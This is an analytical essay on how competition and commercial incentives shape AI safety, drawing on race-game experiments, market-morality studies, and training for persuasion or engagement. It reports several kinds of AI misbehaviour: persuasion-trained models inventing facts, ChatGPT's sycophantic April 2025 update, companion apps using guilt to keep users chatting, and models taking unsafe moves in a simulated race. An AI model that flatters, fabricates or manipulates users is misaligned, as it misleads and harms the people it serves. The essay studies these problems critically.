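A stronger objection is that engineers design AI systems deliberately. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. Engineers choose which systems to keep, borrow ideas across product lines and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. If they and their customers want obedient systems, competition can make AI more docile. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision would be very dangerous.

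Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments, according to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. But they think the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring, because developers select AI for intelligence, which could let it escape control, while farmers didn't breed cows for it. With open-weight models, they add, many users, hobbyists and competitors do the selecting, and nobody is in charge.

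In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that AI developers still act like breeders when there are thousands of them, just as the many breeds of dog arose without a central programme. He thinks developers' varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same dangerous trait. He adds that chess computers became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control.

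This answer is persuasive against the idea that a crowded market by itself produces power-seeking AI. It is much weaker against the worry about careless developers, because a product can do great damage while behaving exactly as its seller wants. Boudry accepts that people can select AI for engagement or for attacks on others, just as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and that this may cause social harm.

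The disagreement is now mostly about how cautious to be in the meantime. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious harm. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete, centralised human control. That would be very hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which anyone can copy. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh want regulators to have a measurable test of when a system can evolve before imposing such controls.

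Regulation can change the direction of selection as well as its speed. If fines and lost customers cut the number of copies of ruthless agents from 1.1 to 0.95 for every copy of a scrupulous one, the ruthless agents' share would fall from 50 to 37 percent in ten generations, even if nobody corrected individual agents. Hendrycks calls for institutions that encourage cooperation and for limits on what AI agents can do, so his argument is best read as a forecast of what happens without effective intervention.

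### Thousands of products on a few models

Hendrycks also describes an optimistic scenario in which one responsible laboratory builds a system so good that almost everyone buys it, and the laboratory's intentions shape most of the world's AI. He considers this highly improbable, but the present industry partly resembles it because most downstream developers build on models from a much smaller number of organisations.

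The products these developers build all start with the safety training that a lab gave the underlying model. A lab that provides access through an API can also update the safeguards for all its customers at once or cut off a customer who misuses the model. Races among a handful of labs matter so much because all these products depend on those labs.

Release and download figures give partial evidence of this dependence. According to Stanford HAI, 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were available through an API, the most common form of access. On Hugging Face, which now holds more than 2 million models, each week's 200 most popular models accounted for about half of all downloads between March 2020 and August 2025.

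Control over the popular open models has spread to more developers. Google and Meta used to be the main developers of these models but now account for a fairly small share of downloads, while the share from users with no listed affiliation has grown. Some of these users' uploads may be altered versions of a large company's model, in which case they still depend on that company, but it no longer decides what people download. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because a firm can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, and products that run through an API don't appear in the counts.

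The safety training that developers inherit with a model prevents only some problems. A startup's tool for screening a bank's loan applicants may refuse to reject people for their religion but still use their postcode to predict who will repay. To find that problem, someone has to compare results for different groups of applicants, and the model's maker doesn't have the bank's data. Developers can also work against the original training, for example by repeatedly adjusting a chatbot's instructions until users spend more time with it.

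A few labs set the safeguards, but thousands of paying developers help decide which safeguards a lab can afford, because they choose which model to build on. If a model refuses too many requests that developers' customers consider reasonable, the developers can switch to another lab's model, and the first lab loses income.

Shared models improve the average more reliably than they prevent the worst case. In the earlier example, 20,000 developers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing serious harm. If inherited safeguards prevented nine out of ten of these harms, and the remaining risks were independent, the chance of at least one would fall from 86 to 18 percent.

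Suppose that 200 of the developers use open-weight models and strip out the safeguards. If they are otherwise as careful as everyone else, the chance that at least one developer causes serious harm rises only to about 20 percent. But people who remove safeguards may do so because they want to do what the safeguards prevent. If each of the 200 has a 1 in 100 chance of causing serious harm, the total chance is 89 percent, slightly higher than it was with no safeguards, even though 99 percent of developers still have them.

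## Do people and firms behave worse when they compete?

Models of AI races predict that companies will cut back on safety when a rival might overtake them, but these models assume that people follow the incentives. Laboratory experiments and records from other industries can test that assumption. Some measure whether people take risks that could hurt them, and others measure whether people harm someone else for money.

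### People in a laboratory AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

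Unsafe moves also earned more in each round, 2.4 points instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. But they made it more likely that a winner or tied player would suffer a setback at the end and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no such risk.

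These rules make a little unsafe play attractive. Over nine rounds, two players who always play safe get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins the race and holds 110.4 points. Even in the 90 percent group, the chance of losing those points is only 10 percent, so the expected payoff is about 99.

The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people who took more risks in a separate gambling task to make more unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. About 56 percent of moves were unsafe in both the 60 percent and 90 percent groups.

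The researchers later added the 10 percent group, which made unsafe moves 64 percent of the time. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for the players' sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other groups.

The best-known results come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they hadn't committed to testing. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In one, a rival's unsafe move in the previous round multiplied the odds of an unsafe move by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks.

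Exploratory findings need caution because some patterns appear by chance. If researchers test twenty unrelated patterns at the usual 5 percent threshold and none of them is real, they still have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. Such findings are worth testing in another experiment, and they are a weak basis for policy until then.

The response to a rival's move is the more believable of the two. Its p-value (the chance of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect) is about 0.002 in the fullest regressions, which remains significant after correcting for twenty tests. It also fits people's tendency to copy each other's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But the effect is much smaller in the regression planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, a rival's unsafe move raises a player's chance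 of making one from 50 to 57 percent, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play. The effect is significant in only one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048), and it applies when both players have just played safe. Among players whose own last move was unsafe, those who were ahead took slightly more risks. The game's rules could also explain some of the pattern without any fear of losing, because a player too far behind to win can't suffer a setback and so earns more from unsafe moves.

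Every player in this experiment had a rival, so the experiment can show how people react to what a competitor does, but not whether they take more risks in competition than they would alone. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a carelessly built loan-screening tool can hurt applicants.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reported how seven language models played the two-player game against copies of themselves. These are the shares of unsafe moves in the first five rounds, leaving out one Gemini model that fell between the other two:

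| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but people varied much more than most of the models. Pham and colleagues sorted all the games into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fit just three. Claude Opus 5 almost always made unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never did when it was 90 percent, whereas GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to the risk.

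Instructions had a very large effect on how the models played. The researchers added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the executive from the most cautious to the most fond of risk raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no connection with how they played. If a company let one of these models decide how much testing to do, the wording of the model's instructions could matter as much as the danger.

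A model can also choose moves without understanding the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't among the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but got expected payoffs right only 17 percent of the time. It played no unsafe moves when the prompt described a technology race, but up to a third of its moves were unsafe when the prompt gave the same rules with a different story. The researchers didn't give the seven models this test, so their rates of unsafe play may not reflect a considered view of the risk. Those rates are also weak evidence of how safe the models are in ordinary use.

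### Do markets weaken morals?

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) gave people a choice between taking €10 and saving a mouse from being gassed. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46 percent took the money. Other people bargained in pairs, each with a buyer and a seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers, 72 percent were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, the figure was 76 percent, according to Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*.

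Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, partly because people in a market can tell themselves that if they don't buy or sell, someone else will. In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn press release, Szech adds that markets made little difference for goods without moral relevance, since nobody needs an excuse for trading those. Engineers who expect their employer to replace them if they refuse a task can likewise tell themselves that someone else would do it.

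However, the people who decided alone did so once, while those in the markets played ten rounds, and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller would accept in any round. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two differences. Their participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the researchers donate 60 francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Some decided alone and others bargained in pairs, and within each arrangement some played one round and others ten. These shares were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less:

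| | One round | Ten rounds, lowest price | Ten rounds, median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% | 57% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% | 57% |

Comparing one round of deciding alone with ten rounds in a market gives almost the same gap that Falk and Szech found. But the market made no significant difference when the number of rounds was equal. Repetition explains the gap, partly because ten rounds give people ten chances to lower their price. Those extra chances can't be the whole explanation, since the share also rose when Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price.

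About 60 percent of those who decided alone for ten rounds changed their price at least once. In their most generous round, these people were as moral as those who played only one round, but in their least generous round, 89 percent would take 10 francs or less. Bartling and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have established, that people may feel a good deed permits them to behave worse later. If the same is true of developers, a single test of a company's conduct would overstate how carefully it behaves over a year of releases.

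People bargaining in pairs face little competition, since neither has a rival who could take the deal instead. Bartling and colleagues didn't repeat the larger market, where "someone else will do it" is a more plausible excuse. Their results therefore remove the main evidence that trading itself makes people less moral, but leave open the effect of rivals.

A market with several sellers is a better test of competition. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Bartling, Weber and Yao let sellers choose between a cheap product that harmed an outsider and a more expensive one that avoided or reduced the harm. Many buyers in Switzerland kept paying extra for the less harmful product, which didn't disappear when more sellers competed. The harmful product was more common in China, although Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others in non-market choices. In both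 countries, people cared less about the outsider when buying than when making a similar choice on their own.

*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, from FORRT's database of replications, reports that a later experiment confirmed that many people in such markets act responsibly. Their behavior differed only slightly depending on whether the harm fell on one person or was spread over many. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where a product may do a little harm to each of a million people. But buyers in these experiments generally knew which product was harmful, whereas a bank choosing a loan-screening tool may not know which tools are harmful.

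### One question, forty-five experiments

The result of a single experiment depends heavily on how its designers define competition and morality, so Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked 45 research teams to design their own online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments, and then to a version with or without competition. The teams registered their plans in advance and the organisers published every result, so disappointing findings could not be left out.

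In one design, people solved puzzles for five minutes, reported their own scores, and earned £0.10 for each correct answer they reported. In the competitive version, they earned another £0.70 if they reported more correct answers than a randomly chosen person. The researchers measured immorality by how much people exaggerated their scores. Another team gave £10 to the winner of a tedious computer task and then gave everyone £0.50 to keep or donate. A third team gave out symbolic medals for performance and then let people add to or reduce each other's money.

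On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The pooled effect was −0.085 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.147 to −0.022). A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who competed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect.

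The true effect also varied widely between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19, about twice the average effect. If these effects follow a bell curve too, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Of the 45 experiments, eight found that competition made behaviour worse and two found that it made behaviour better, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, while 35 were inconclusive. A single famous experiment, such as the one with the mice, is therefore a poor guide to the effect of competition in general.

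In 26 of the designs, behaving badly could help a person win, as it can in an AI race. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference in effect between these designs and the rest, but they warn that they had too few designs to detect a moderate difference. Their estimate also shrinks to about −0.06 when they exclude four experiments in which people dropped out at different rates with and without competition.

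A small average effect could still matter for rare and serious misconduct. Suppose behaviour follows a bell curve and competition shifts everyone 0.085 standard deviations toward worse behaviour. Misconduct that one person in 10,000 would commit without competition would then become about 40 percent more common. The experiments involved only small sums and minor dishonesty, so they can't show whether the most extreme people shift as much as the average person.

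### Emissions tests and protein structures

In the United States, private garages do many of the legally required vehicle emissions tests. Drivers want their cars to pass, but the extra pollution from a wrongly passed car harms other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages to study whether garages with more competitors were more lenient.

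*Customer-Driven Misconduct* found that garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates on emissions tests and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Suppose a regular customer is worth $300 in future business. If 5 percent of customers leave after a failed test when there is no other garage nearby, failing a car costs the garage $15 on average. If 25 percent leave when there are several, it costs $75. Competition can therefore make garages more lenient without changing anyone's morals.

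The result is an association, because nobody assigned competitors to garages at random. Areas with many garages might also have newer and cleaner cars, which would raise pass rates without any leniency, so the comparison depends on how well it adjusts for such differences. But cleaner cars wouldn't explain why customers whose cars failed were more likely to leave when they had more garages to choose from. Bennett and colleagues argue that leniency is especially tempting when garages can't compete freely on price.

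Competition to be first can also lower the quality of work, even when nobody wants the work to be bad. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which records standard measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025) used these measures in *Race to the Bottom* to study what happens when several teams race to publish the same kind of discovery.

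They reason that a team that spends longer improving its work risks losing credit to a rival. Suppose another month of work makes a structure 3 percent more valuable to the team, and publishing second halves that value. Waiting then pays only if the chance of a rival publishing that month is below about 6 percent. A team working on an obscure protein can take its time because it is less likely to have rivals. The most important structures should attract the most competition and therefore be the most rushed.

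The records fit this prediction. Hill and Stein estimated how important each structure looked before anyone had solved it. The structures that looked more important attracted more teams and were solved faster, but the results were of lower quality. Important proteins might be harder to study, which would lower quality even without a race. To separate the two explanations, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs put less weight on publishing first, many of them in large publicly funded consortia. The link between importance and poor quality was weaker among these scientists, which suggests that racing caused much of the link.

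### How far do these results apply to AI companies?

Structural biology is the closest comparison for frontier labs, because a few expert teams compete for credit for being first and outsiders can't always spot rushed work quickly. But biologists have agreed measures of quality, and another team can redo a poor structure. AI safety has no equally accepted measure, and an open-weight release can't be withdrawn. A rushed AI release could therefore be harder to notice and correct than a rushed protein structure.

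Garages have more in common with downstream developers, since there are many of both and their customers can easily leave. A chatbot company may lose users to a more permissive rival, much as a strict garage loses drivers. But AI developers can usually also keep customers by competing on price and features. The comparison also fails when customers want strictness, as a bank that fears lawsuits might.

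AI companies also compete for far larger sums than the £2 prize in the laboratory race. Multiplying every payoff in that game by a billion wouldn't change which move has the highest expected payoff. It could change how people behave, because someone with a valuable business has more to lose from a setback than a volunteer with a few pounds. That makes companies more careful about accidents that would ruin them, but it does much less to protect outsiders from harms the company never pays for.

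The public watches the leading AI companies much more closely than garages or anonymous volunteers. This could help. A study by Bartling, Valero and colleagues (2024), reported by the German science news service idw, found that public discussion can encourage people in markets to act more responsibly. The study left out differences in income and nationality, which could make lasting agreements harder to reach through discussion. Public pressure also works only on what people can see. Users may notice when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they can't easily tell if a company has cut its testing from six weeks to two.

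AI companies deal with the same rivals for years, which in theory lets them reward restraint and punish cheating. Repetition alone doesn't seem to make people behave better. Bartling and colleagues gave people in their ten-round market a new partner each round, so nobody could build a reputation. Behaviour was worse than in the one-round market, though on average it stayed stable across the rounds. In the AI race game, players faced the same rival throughout and tended to respond in kind to safe and unsafe moves. Two labs that can check each other's precautions may therefore keep each other careful, but one visible lapse could lead both to become less careful, even if neither wants that.

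## Does training AI on what sells make it less honest?

Commercial pressure can change an AI model's behaviour even if nobody at the company decides to be careless. After a model's main training, developers usually score its answers and adjust the model to give more answers like the ones that score well. The score may depend on users' ratings, clicks, sales or how often people return. If flattery or exaggeration raises the score, the model will flatter or exaggerate more.

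Even a slight preference for flattery among users can make a chatbot much more flattering. Suppose 10 percent of its answers are flattering, and users prefer a flattering answer to a plain one 60 percent of the time. The developer generates answers in random pairs, keeps the preferred answer from each pair and retrains the model on the ones it kept. The flattering share rises to about 12 percent after one round and 43 percent after ten. The same kind of selection spreads profitable habits among firms, but here it happens inside one product.

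If people preferred correct answers by the same margin, this procedure would make the chatbot more accurate. It is dangerous only when people like an answer that is false or bad for them.

### Models trained to win customers, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried a similar procedure on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

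For each item, the model wrote two versions. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated twenty audience members, who each gave their thoughts on the versions and picked one. In one training method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers discarded the losing version and trained the model to write more like the winning one. In the other, text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of both versions.

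A third AI model, GPT-4o, then checked the texts for misrepresentation in sales pitches and for invented figures in campaign statements and posts. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Choices won against the untrained model | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
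| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The problem grew in five of the six rows. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and contained fewer invented figures.

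### What the headline percentages mean

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing. The first figure means that the trained model won 56.3 percent of choices, 6.3 points more than an even split, not that a shop would sell 6.3 percent more. The two figures also come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points increased deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent, while the one that increased it by 14.0 percent gained 5.9 points.

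The figures for harm are relative increases, meaning the change divided by the starting level. A rise from 2.28 to 2.60 percent is a 14 percent relative increase, but only about three more misleading pitches per 1,000. Even that increase is uncertain, because El and Zou ran the automated check three times, and in two of the runs it flagged 2.54 percent of pitches both before and after training.

The abstract reports a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation alongside a 7.5 percent gain in engagement. The rise in disinformation amounts to about 31 more posts per 1,000 and was similar in all three runs. The percentage is large because few posts contained invented figures to begin with. If 20 percent had, the same 31 posts would have been a rise of only 16 percent. Small changes can still matter at scale, since three more misleading pitches per 1,000 would mean about 3,000 more for a retailer that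 generates a million.

### How reliable are the simulated customers and judges?

The simulated audience is a rough substitute for the public. One model played all twenty people, and the two example biographies in the paper belong to film characters. El and Zou repeated the tests with profiles of people that listed only their age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation rose by 18 percent on average. But invented figures in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and the results for social media posts ranged from a 77 percent rise to a 25 percent fall.

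In a test with 38 human participants, people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. But nobody received a product, so no buyer could discover a false claim and return the goods or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims.

The automated check for disinformation flags any number that isn't in the source, so it could flag a harmless sum and would miss a false statement that contains no numbers. El and Zou checked 20 texts by hand for each kind of problem, and for most kinds they agreed with the automated result on 18. That agreement is fairly good, but the check isn't precise enough to establish a change of three pitches per 1,000.

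The researchers compared the trained models with the originals and with each other, but not with a model trained on randomly chosen versions, which would have shown how much of the change came from the extra training itself. The experiment makes it plausible that training for popularity can make a model less honest, even when the model is told to be truthful, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real market.

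### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

This problem appeared in ChatGPT when it had hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the chatbot became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

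Before release, the update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday, 25 April 2025. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems such as deception block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers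 try some updates early.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users in the A/B test were more likely to return each day to the flattering version, and that the return rate had become an important measure at the company. The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, but going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

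In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering and which outside experts considered safer. Some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and cited a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Commercial pressure therefore continued after the company understood the problem with flattery. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return because ChatGPT is useful.

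### Personal advice

The best evidence that people can like what is bad for them comes from research on personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by other users to be in the wrong in a personal conflict. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

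Cheng and colleagues (2025 preprint) then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, were more willing to use it again, and rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality. A company that trained on those ratings would reward the advice that made people less willing to repair their relationships. The study measured people's intentions just after the chat, not how many later apologised.

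*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found milder effects in a longer trial, which followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used no chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no different. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could be harmful, so the average effect across all uses may be smaller.

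In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a chatbot's style therefore wouldn't remove the incentive to flatter.

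### Companion apps and saying goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. Most earn money from subscriptions, paid extras or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had an AI model chat briefly with six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional tactic to delay the user's exit. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, never did this.

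These results don't show where the tactics came from. Training on engagement could have produced them, but so could deliberate design or users who write their own characters on some of the apps.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. A company that measured only minutes and messages would count these conversations as successes.

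### Advertising in assistants

Advertising can give a company more reason to keep people talking to its chatbot. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same revenue whether they ask ten questions or a hundred, as long as they renew, but advertising revenue grows as users ask more questions and see more advertisements. Advertising also gives the company a reason to favour its advertisers' products in the chatbot's answers.

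On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with logged-in adults in the United States, and by August it had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The company says that advertisements don't change ChatGPT's answers. If that is true, they don't bias its recommendations, but OpenAI still has an incentive to increase use.

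More use isn't always better for users. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reported that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 4,076 people and ran a separate study with 981. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more.

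Competitors have taken different positions on advertising. Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertisements, according to AINews. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic uses this promise in its marketing, and that in January 2026 Google said it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini assistant. Competition can therefore reward restraint if enough customers care about it, though Google can also wait because it already sells advertisements in search.

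### Do customers punish dishonest AI?

If customers left products they distrusted, training on what sells would eventually favour honesty. People do notice strong flattery. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated a highly sycophantic chatbot 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than a restrained one, a very large difference. Complaints from users also helped end the April 2025 update within days.

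Users seem to object less to milder flattery. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, yet it remained the default until August. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who could no longer trust ChatGPT's evaluations, but users reported a loss of trust in only about 1.3 percent of the discussions it studied. Complaints are also weak evidence that people stopped using the product.

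De Freitas and colleagues asked another 1,137 people to read a companion's reply to a goodbye and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the companion begged the user to stay and 74 after it pretended to grab the user's arm. It was 43 after the companion promised one more thing, not significantly different from the neutral reply. In this experiment, crude manipulation made people more likely to say they would quit, but the tactic that had kept people chatting longest did not.

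Competition can also push a company to improve its product. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff that the company would delay its advertising plans to work on ChatGPT itself. That work might make ChatGPT's answers more accurate, more appealing or both. OpenAI began testing advertising about two months later.

Businesses have stronger reasons to pay for accuracy and better ways to check it. A bank can compare a loan-screening tool's predictions with later repayments, and a software company can test the code that a model writes. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel rarely learns what better advice would have achieved. It is reasonable to expect businesses to pay for accuracy, but none of these studies tested business buyers. Businesses would also have this incentive only for errors that cost them money.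 The sellers in El and Zou's simulation are businesses too, and they gain from an exaggerated pitch as long as their customers bear the cost.

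## What have investors and rivals changed at the leading AI companies?

Customers' ratings can change how a model behaves, while investors and rivals can change who controls the company, how long it tests a model and whether it slows down. Companies rarely say they made a safety decision because of money, so it helps to compare their stated reasons with the timing of the decision, what investors had asked for and who else could have forced it.

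### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board kept control and owed its duty to the mission of developing AI that benefits everyone, not to the investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

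Investors had no vote in either decision. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them owned shares and expected to sell some soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. They may also have been loyal to Altman, or angry that the board explained so little, but nobody can separate these motives. Strümke and colleagues argued that developers could resist an employer by collectively refusing to work. OpenAI's staff did almost that, but their aim was to bring back a chief executive, and they had Microsoft's help.

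There is little evidence that the dispute was between safety and profit, though people often describe it that way. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) similarly treats it as a sign of tension over the push for faster progress, among other things. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the affair for OpenAI, found that the old board had lost trust in Altman and hadn't acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. Both accounts could be right, because a board that can't rely on what its chief executive tells it can't oversee safety. Pressure from investors doesn't explain the dismissal, but Microsoft's offer and the employees' shares help to explain why it lasted only five days.

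### OpenAI's new corporate form

OpenAI had capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their stake and later investors' at lower multiples, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Such a cap removes only the largest gains, but venture investors depend on those. If an investment has a 2 percent chance of paying 300 times the stake and otherwise pays nothing, its expected return is six times the stake. A cap of 100 times reduces that to twice the stake.

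In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit would have given up control. OpenAI said it needed far more capital than it had once expected, and that people investing such sums wanted ordinary shares. Some investors also set a deadline. When the Japanese company SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, it said the sum could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

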